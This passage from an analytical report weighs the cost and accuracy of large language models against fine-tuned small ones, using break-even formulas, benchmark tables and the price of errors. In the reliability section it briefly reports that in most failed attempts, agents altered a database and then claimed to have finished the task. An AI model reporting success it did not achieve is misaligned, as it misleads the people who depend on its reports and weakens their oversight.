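where accuracy is in percentage points, T is the average number of tokens generated, and ln is the natural logarithm. GPT-5.4 loses 2.8 points for its 3,177 tokens and ends up at 79.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash loses 22.4 points for its 83,585 and ends up at 60.1, although it is as accurate and costs half as much. Qwen3.5-9B scores below zero. The formula suits a researcher who wants to know which models reason concisely, or a user who is waiting for an answer. For a purchasing decision, it penalises tokens that may be almost free.

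### The cost of a token on a firm's own processor

When a firm runs a model on its own processor, the cost depends on how busy the processor is:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the time that the processor is busy. Suppose the firm rents one processor for $2 an hour to run a tuned model of about 8 billion parameters. When busy, the processor reads 25,000 tokens a second and writes 2,500, counting all the requests it handles at once. These speeds are assumptions, and real ones depend heavily on the model, the hardware and the length of the texts. Writing then costs $0.22 per million tokens at full use and $2.22 at 10%.

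Each letter has 1,000 tokens, and the tuned model doesn't need the firm's rules in its prompt. If it writes 100 tokens, a letter takes 0.04 seconds to read and 0.04 seconds to answer. If it also reasons for 900 tokens, a letter takes 0.44 seconds in all. For a million letters, that comes to:

| | 100 tokens written per letter | 1,000 tokens written per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 22 hours | 122 hours |
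| Cost at full use | $44 | $244 |
| Cost at 10% use | $444 | $2,444 |

Reasoning makes the job about 5.5 times as expensive, and leaving the processor idle 90% of the time makes it 10 times as expensive. Even the highest cost is a small fraction of the $64,000 that the job would cost with GPT-6 Astra.

The firm could also use DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-6 Astra. The OckBench bills imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $0.28 per million output tokens. If it wrote 1,000 tokens per letter, its output for the million letters would cost about $280, plus a charge for reading them. The $280 is close to the cost of the firm's own processor at full use and about a ninth of the cost at 10% use. This is the economies-of-scale objection that Belcak and colleagues largely conceded.

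Processors are often underused because a system that must answer immediately needs enough capacity for its busiest hour. If a million letters a month need only 22 hours of processing, a processor rented all month is busy 3% of the time and costs $1,440, or 0.14 cents per letter. If the letters can wait until the evening, the firm can rent the processor only for the hours it needs and pay about $44. A firm with many small tasks can also share one processor among them, because LoRA adapters are small enough for several to use the same copy of the base model.

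At these assumed speeds, Qwen3.5-9B's 116,200 tokens per OckBench question would take 46 seconds of processor time, which costs 2.6 cents if the processor is always busy and 26 cents if it is busy 10% of the time. The 397-billion-parameter model cost about 6.2 cents per question from a provider. The small model would be cheaper per question only if the firm kept its processor busy more than about 42% of the time. Even at full use, it would cost more per correct answer, because it answers only a third as many questions correctly.

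## Weighing effectiveness against cost

A firm that has measured the accuracy and cost of several models still has to decide how much extra accuracy is worth. Researchers combine the two measurements in different ways, and the choice of method can change which model ranks highest.

### Pareto frontiers

A firm can start by discarding any model if another is better on either cost or accuracy and at least as good on the other. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, where switching from one model to another means either paying more or giving up accuracy.

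Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, drew a frontier for Khan Academy, an education non-profit whose AI assistant asks high-school students to explain their answers in mathematics. Five models from OpenAI and Google judged whether 900 of these conversations met a set of marking criteria. Frohn compared their verdicts with those of three human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Out of 19 combinations of model and reasoning effort, Frohn put five on the frontier:

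| Model and reasoning effort | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, none | 0.750 | $0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 0.756 | $0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, high | 0.771 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, medium | 0.782 | $2.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 0.794 | $3.88 |

The frontier rules out some choices. GPT-5.4 at high effort cost $6.12 and reached only 0.763, so Khan Academy has no reason to use it. But the frontier doesn't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is worth 14 times the price of GPT-5.4 Nano. Frohn says that depends on the consequences of scoring errors, which the frontier leaves out.

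A model's place on the frontier can also depend on score differences that are not statistically significant. Frohn's tests found no significant difference between the three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly better, so the middle rankings might change with another 900 conversations. By Frohn's own figures, GPT-5.4 Mini at high effort (0.763 for $1.85) also belongs on the frontier.

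When several models tie on accuracy, only the cheapest of them is on the cost-accuracy frontier. In *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026), 50 models answered 100 hard multiple-choice questions in actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance. Four of them got 98 right, at costs ranging from about 9 cents to more than $1.50 for the whole test. A firm with this specific job should take the cheapest of the four, or an open model with 120 billion parameters that got 97 right for less than a cent.

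However, the result depends on the test. Another 100 questions, all calculations, gave the models no answer options to choose from. The best score was 87%, and the strongest reasoning models led strong models without reasoning by about 15 points. A frontier based on the multiple-choice test alone would have left out most of the expensive models' advantage.

### Composite scores

Some researchers avoid the choice by merging everything into a single number. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis*, propose a Performance-Efficiency Ratio:

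PER = (accuracy × throughput × memory × latency)^(1/4)

Before multiplying, they rescale each factor so that the best model in the test gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For memory and latency, the best model is the one with the lowest value. They scored 16 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, none of them tuned for the tasks, and concluded that small models came out ahead everywhere. These are some of the scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

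| Model | Accuracy | PER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.0% | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69.9% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.9% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.0% | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.8% | 0.00 |

A model that gets 42% of the problems wrong scores nine times as high as one that gets 8% wrong. Three of the formula's four factors measure speed or size, so accuracy has only a quarter of the weight. This weighting is an implicit judgment about what accuracy is worth, and few firms would agree with it.

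Another problem with the rescaling is that each model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Llama-3.1-70B gets 0.07 only because Qwen2.5-72B uses slightly more memory. If Cao and colleagues had left Qwen2.5-72B out, Llama-3.1-70B would have tied for the most memory and scored zero, even with the same accuracy and speed.

A firm that has to fit a model onto a phone cares more about memory than a firm that rents processors. Listing the models that fit and choosing the most accurate one handles that more directly than a weighted score. OckBench's score, which subtracts points for length, also has a built-in weight, but its formula shows how many points of accuracy it deducts for a given number of tokens.

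### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use a measure that needs no weights. If one attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, a firm that keeps trying needs 1/R attempts on average, so a correct answer costs

C / R

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.001 per answer and is right 10% of the time, and an accurate model costs $0.02 per answer and is right 95% of the time. The cheap model then costs $0.01 per correct answer and the accurate one about $0.021. By this measure the cheap model is about twice as good, but it produces 9,000 wrong answers for every 1,000 correct ones. The measure includes the $9 spent generating those wrong answers but not the damage they do.

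That is reasonable if the firm can recognise a wrong answer for free and throw it away. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) applies the measure to such a case. A model writes rules for spotting attacks, a program checks whether each rule is valid, and the model tries again if it isn't. An invalid rule costs only the tokens for another attempt. A firm that sorts letters has no such program, so its wrong labels go into the files.

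Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object to the idea of retrying until the model succeeds, because a model that gets 95% of questions right may answer the same 95 out of 100 correctly every time and never get the other five right. Erol and colleagues' definition mostly avoids this objection, because they estimate R separately for each problem and treat the cost as infinite when R is zero. The objection does apply to the common shortcut of dividing a benchmark's total bill by the number of correct answers.

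To keep the cost finite, Erol and colleagues let a human expert take over any problem that the expert can solve more cheaply than the model. These are their average costs per problem for four models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Adding two-digit numbers | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.000048 | $15.33 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $14.01 |
| o1 | $0.019 | $2.85 |
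| o3-mini | $0.0011 | $2.03 |

For addition, the small model was about 400 times cheaper than o1. On the competition problems it was the most expensive of the four, presumably because the expert had to solve most of them. The expert's fee adds the cost of failures to the total, so the small model loses its advantage on hard problems. The calculation still assumes that somebody knows which answers are wrong.

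### The price of error

Zellinger and Thomson charge for errors directly. They give each query a reward, which is always negative because it adds up what the query costs:

reward = −(C + λL × L + λE × E + λA × A)

Here C is the cost of the query and L is the time it takes in seconds. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the system declines to answer. The three λ's are prices in dollars. The price of error, λE, is the most the firm would pay to avoid one wrong answer. The best model has the highest average reward.

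If we ignore time and refusals, the cheap model in the example above costs $0.001 + 0.90 × λE per query, and the accurate one costs $0.02 + 0.05 × λE. The two are equal when an error costs about 2.2 cents. If an error costs 50 cents, the cheap model costs about 45 cents per query and the accurate one about 4.5 cents, so the cheap model is about ten times as expensive even though its cost per correct answer is lower.

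The difficult part is estimating the price. Zellinger and Thomson work through medical diagnosis as an example. They take the average malpractice payout as $500,000 and assume that a doctor faces one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is then

(2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ 1/1,500

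and the expected cost of an error is about $333. (Elsewhere they round this up to $1,000.) The figure covers only what the doctor might have to pay. The harm to patients who never sue isn't in it, so a hospital that used it would be undervaluing accuracy.

The main experiment tested three reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B) and three models that don't reason before answering (GPT-4.1 and two versions of Llama) on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. If time costs nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice on average once an error cost more than $0.20. The paper's abstract gives this threshold as $0.01, but its results section and graph give $0.20. Both figures are low compared with the $1.67 an error costs if a worker on $20 an hour has to spend five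 minutes redoing the task.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the return on adopting language models in security work, also adds the costs of checking answers and fixing errors to the model's cost. It cites research in which accuracy and the cost of correction mattered more than the model's price.

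The advice to buy the most powerful model assumes that it makes the fewest errors. The experiment tested six general models from 2024 and 2025, all with at least 70 billion parameters and none tuned for the task. When a tuned small model is more accurate, as Granite was in He and colleagues' test of clarifying questions, a higher price of error favours the small model.

Assigning the same cost to every error is also crude. A firm may lose a customer if it overlooks a cancellation, but it loses only a few minutes if it files a complaint under "general enquiry". Two models with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in cost, so the firm should multiply the number of each kind of error by the cost of that kind.

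### Success in every trial

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model fails at random or always on the same tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test of 507 office tasks in which an agent interacts with a simulated user and changes records in a database, for example to refund an order, amend a booking or grant an employee access to a system. Each model attempted every task 20 times. A program then checked whether the database contained the right changes and no others.

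The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded, how many tasks the model completed in all 20 trials, and the total bill divided by the number of successful attempts and by the number of tasks it always completed:

| Model | One attempt | Tasks completed 20 times out of 20 | Cost per success | Cost per task always completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
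| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | $0.177 | $24.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | $0.475 | $13.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 0 | $0.993 | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success of the 18 models tested. GPT-6 Astra ranks eighth by that measure, but it completed nearly three times as many tasks reliably and ranks second by cost per reliably completed task.

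Astra was consistent on most tasks. It always completed 231, never completed 147, and had mixed results on only 129, whereas Kimi K3 had mixed results on 408. A firm that can check the result and try again would do better with Kimi, which completed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials, against 71% for Astra. A firm that can't check results would prefer Astra, because the firm can find out which tasks Astra handles and give the rest to people.

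Checking whether an agent succeeded is hard because its last message can be misleading. In 81% of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent changed the database and then ended with a message implying that it had finished the task.

The ranking by cost also depends on which prices are used. Li and colleagues used the cheapest offers on a marketplace in September 2026, which for Astra were half OpenAI's list prices. At list prices, Astra would cost about $14.90 per task it always completed, more than Claude Opus 5. The models rented from providers could write at most 4,096 tokens per response, which may have hurt the performance of those that reason at length.

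Qwen3.5-9B, the only small model in the table, had some of the cheapest tokens in the test, but it failed so often that each success cost twice as much as with Claude Opus 5. Reinforcement fine-tuning raised its success rate to 13.3%. If the tuned version used as many tokens as before, a success would cost about 42 cents, three times as much as with GPT-5.4. The same kind of training raised the mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%, above Astra's on single attempts. Li and colleagues didn't report how reliably the tuned models repeat a success, so it's unclear whether tuning would also improve results on the 20-trial measure.

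A firm can sometimes pay for more reliability by asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the cost of doing this for a puzzle that takes just over a million steps, all of which must be right. Of the proprietary models, GPT-4.1 nano had the cheapest tokens and o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but GPT-4.1 mini would solve the whole puzzle at by far the lowest cost. But voting corrects only random errors. When Frohn replaced a single verdict with the majority of seven, agreement with the human raters hardly changed, because a model that misreads a marking criterion makes the same mistake every time.

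### When tuning pays for itself

The price of error also makes it possible to work out how many queries a firm needs before a tuned small model pays off. Let N be the number of queries, p the price of error, c the cost of one query and e the error rate, with L for the large model and S for the small one. F is the fixed cost of the small model, which covers labels, training, testing and upkeep. The large model costs the firm

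N × (cL + p × eL)

in total, and the small one costs

F + N × (cS + p × eS)

The small model is cheaper when

N × [(cL − cS) − p × (eS − eL)] > F

The expression in square brackets is the firm's saving per query on the bill, minus its loss per query from extra errors. If the expression is negative, the small model costs the firm more overall than the large one, however many queries there are.

In an illustrative case, a large model costs $0.02 per query and is wrong 6% of the time, while a small fine-tuned model costs $0.0005 and is wrong 8% of the time. Each error costs $0.50, and the small model has a fixed cost of $20,000. Using the small model saves $0.0195 per query in inference but adds $0.01 in expected error costs, for a net saving of $0.0095. At that rate, recovering the fixed cost takes about 2.1 million queries. If an error costs $0.975 or more, the extra errors cancel the whole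 saving.

The next table gives the number of queries needed at different prices of error. The last column shows what happens if tuning makes the small model more accurate than the large one:

| Price of error | Small model wrong 8% of the time | Small model wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.03 million | 1.03 million |
| $0.10 | 1.14 million | 0.98 million |
| $0.50 | 2.11 million | 0.82 million |
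| $0.90 | 13.3 million | 0.70 million |
| $5.00 | never | 0.29 million |

When an error costs little, the two columns are almost the same and the firm can decide on volume alone, but when an error is expensive, a three-point difference in the error rate determines the choice. Price may therefore be the right basis for choosing a model for one job, and accuracy for another.

This comparison depends on good estimates of the error rates. Suppose the firm tests both models on 500 letters and finds the 2-point gap in the example. The standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, so the small model could plausibly be 5 points worse than the large one or 1 point better. At $0.50 per error, the small model could break even after as few as about 780,000 queries, or never. Spending more of F on test labels would help the firm avoid a much more expensive mistake.

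The rule also has to compare the tuned model with the right alternative. Frohn's cheapest setting, GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, cost $0.00027 per call, less than the small model in the example. Compared with that setting, tuning saves no money per call, so only fewer errors can justify its cost.

### What labels and training cost

Published figures for F are scarce, and most leave out the largest item, the cost of labels. Training for a narrow task takes little compute. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that training a small decision model on 4,000 labels took 17 seconds on one processor, but it doesn't measure what the labels cost. The model's commercial rival, Jev, needs no labels and charges $0.016 per 1,000 decisions. If each label cost 10 cents, the 4,000 labels would cost $400, and the firm would have to make 25 million decisions to recover that through lower bills. Accuracy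 was the stronger reason to tune in that study, because the tuned model reached a level that Jev didn't reach without labels.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), written for political scientists, estimates that tuning a small classifier of reports on terrorist attacks costs $5 to $15 in processor time. Running three commercial models once over all 170,623 records would have cost about $148. A full project would cost 5 to 20 times as much as one pass, because researchers rerun the models while they develop and check their prompts. The large model therefore has a fixed cost too, and F in the rule should be the difference between the two models' fixed costs. However, the records came from a database that already had labels, which most firms would have to buy.

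Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, tuned Gemma-3-12B to extract the type of any bleeding in the skull, such as recent or old, from radiologists' reports on head scans. Gemma-3-12B is slightly above the size limit for a small model. They tuned it on 2,000 real reports that GPT-4o had labelled. On 100 reports labelled by radiologists, the tuned model's F1 was 0.845, compared with 0.850 for GPT-4o and 0.667 for the untuned Gemma.

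Labels and training together cost about $6, so tuning pays for itself at roughly 900 reports a year over three years. This excludes the radiologists' time. Not counting the test reports, which a hospital would need whichever model it chose, a trainee radiologist labelled 100 validation reports and a senior one verified them. If labelling and verifying each took two minutes per report, at $150 an hour, this work would add $1,000 and raise the break-even point to about 150,000 reports a year.

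Mansuri and colleagues also tried a cheaper source of training data, having GPT-4o invent reports instead of labelling real ones. Models trained on as many as 2,000 invented reports did no better than the untuned Gemma. The team trained 20 models in all, and a firm should count its own failed attempts in F. GPT-4o is also an old model to compare against, and a hospital that needed better training labels than GPT-4o's would have had to pay people to produce them.

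*TRACER* (2026) calculates how long it takes to recover the cost of training a model that decides how much of each tool's output to keep in an agent's history. Training cost $2,800, and the model saves about 39,000 input tokens per session, worth 11.7 cents at $3 per million. At 1,000 sessions a day, the savings cover the training cost in about 24 days. The calculation leaves out maintenance, latency and any change in how often the agent succeeds. The result also depends on the input price. If most of the history were cached and the provider charged a tenth of the price, recovering the training cost would take about 240 days.

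### What the rule leaves out

Some requirements are limits that the rule can't treat as costs. A model that exceeds Airbnb's time limit, for example, is useless at any price. Hospitals generally can't send patient records outside the institution, which is a large part of why Mansuri and colleagues wanted a model they could run themselves. The firm should remove models that break such limits before applying the rule. If speed is desirable but not required, the firm can add a price of latency to c, as Zellinger and Thomson do.

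A model on the firm's own machines also stays the same until the firm changes it. A provider may change or retire a rented model, and the firm then has to test the replacement and perhaps rewrite its prompts. This can add considerably to the cost of using the large model for a hospital that has to validate every version.

The rule treats F as a one-time payment, but the firm may have to retrain the model as customers write about new products and the firm adds categories. If it retrains every six months, it needs to break even within six months, which in the example takes about 350,000 letters a month. A firm with 100,000 letters a month would need 21 months to recover the first F, and by then it would have paid for retraining three times.

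New general models can also change the result of this comparison. Suppose that a year later a large model comes out at half the price, $0.01 per query, with the same error rate. The small model's saving per query shrinks to $0.0095, which is less than the $0.01 that its extra errors cost, so it now costs more overall at any volume. The same happens if the large model's price stays at $0.02 and its error rate falls from 6% to 4%. Both changes are plausible, since Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to hard mathematical problems roughly halved every few months from May 2024 to February 2025.

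A firm that tunes a model should therefore spread the cost over only the queries it expects before the next change. Recovering the cost is harder if the firm has also bought a machine for that one task. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that a $2,000 graphics card could pay for itself within three months compared with using that year's commercial models, but a card that sits idle most of the day takes longer.

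The labels used for fine-tuning keep most of their value when a firm replaces its model. If a better small model comes out, the firm can train it on the same labels, so the second round of tuning costs much less than the first. If a large model turns out to be the better choice, the firm can use some of the labels as examples in the prompt and the rest to test the model.
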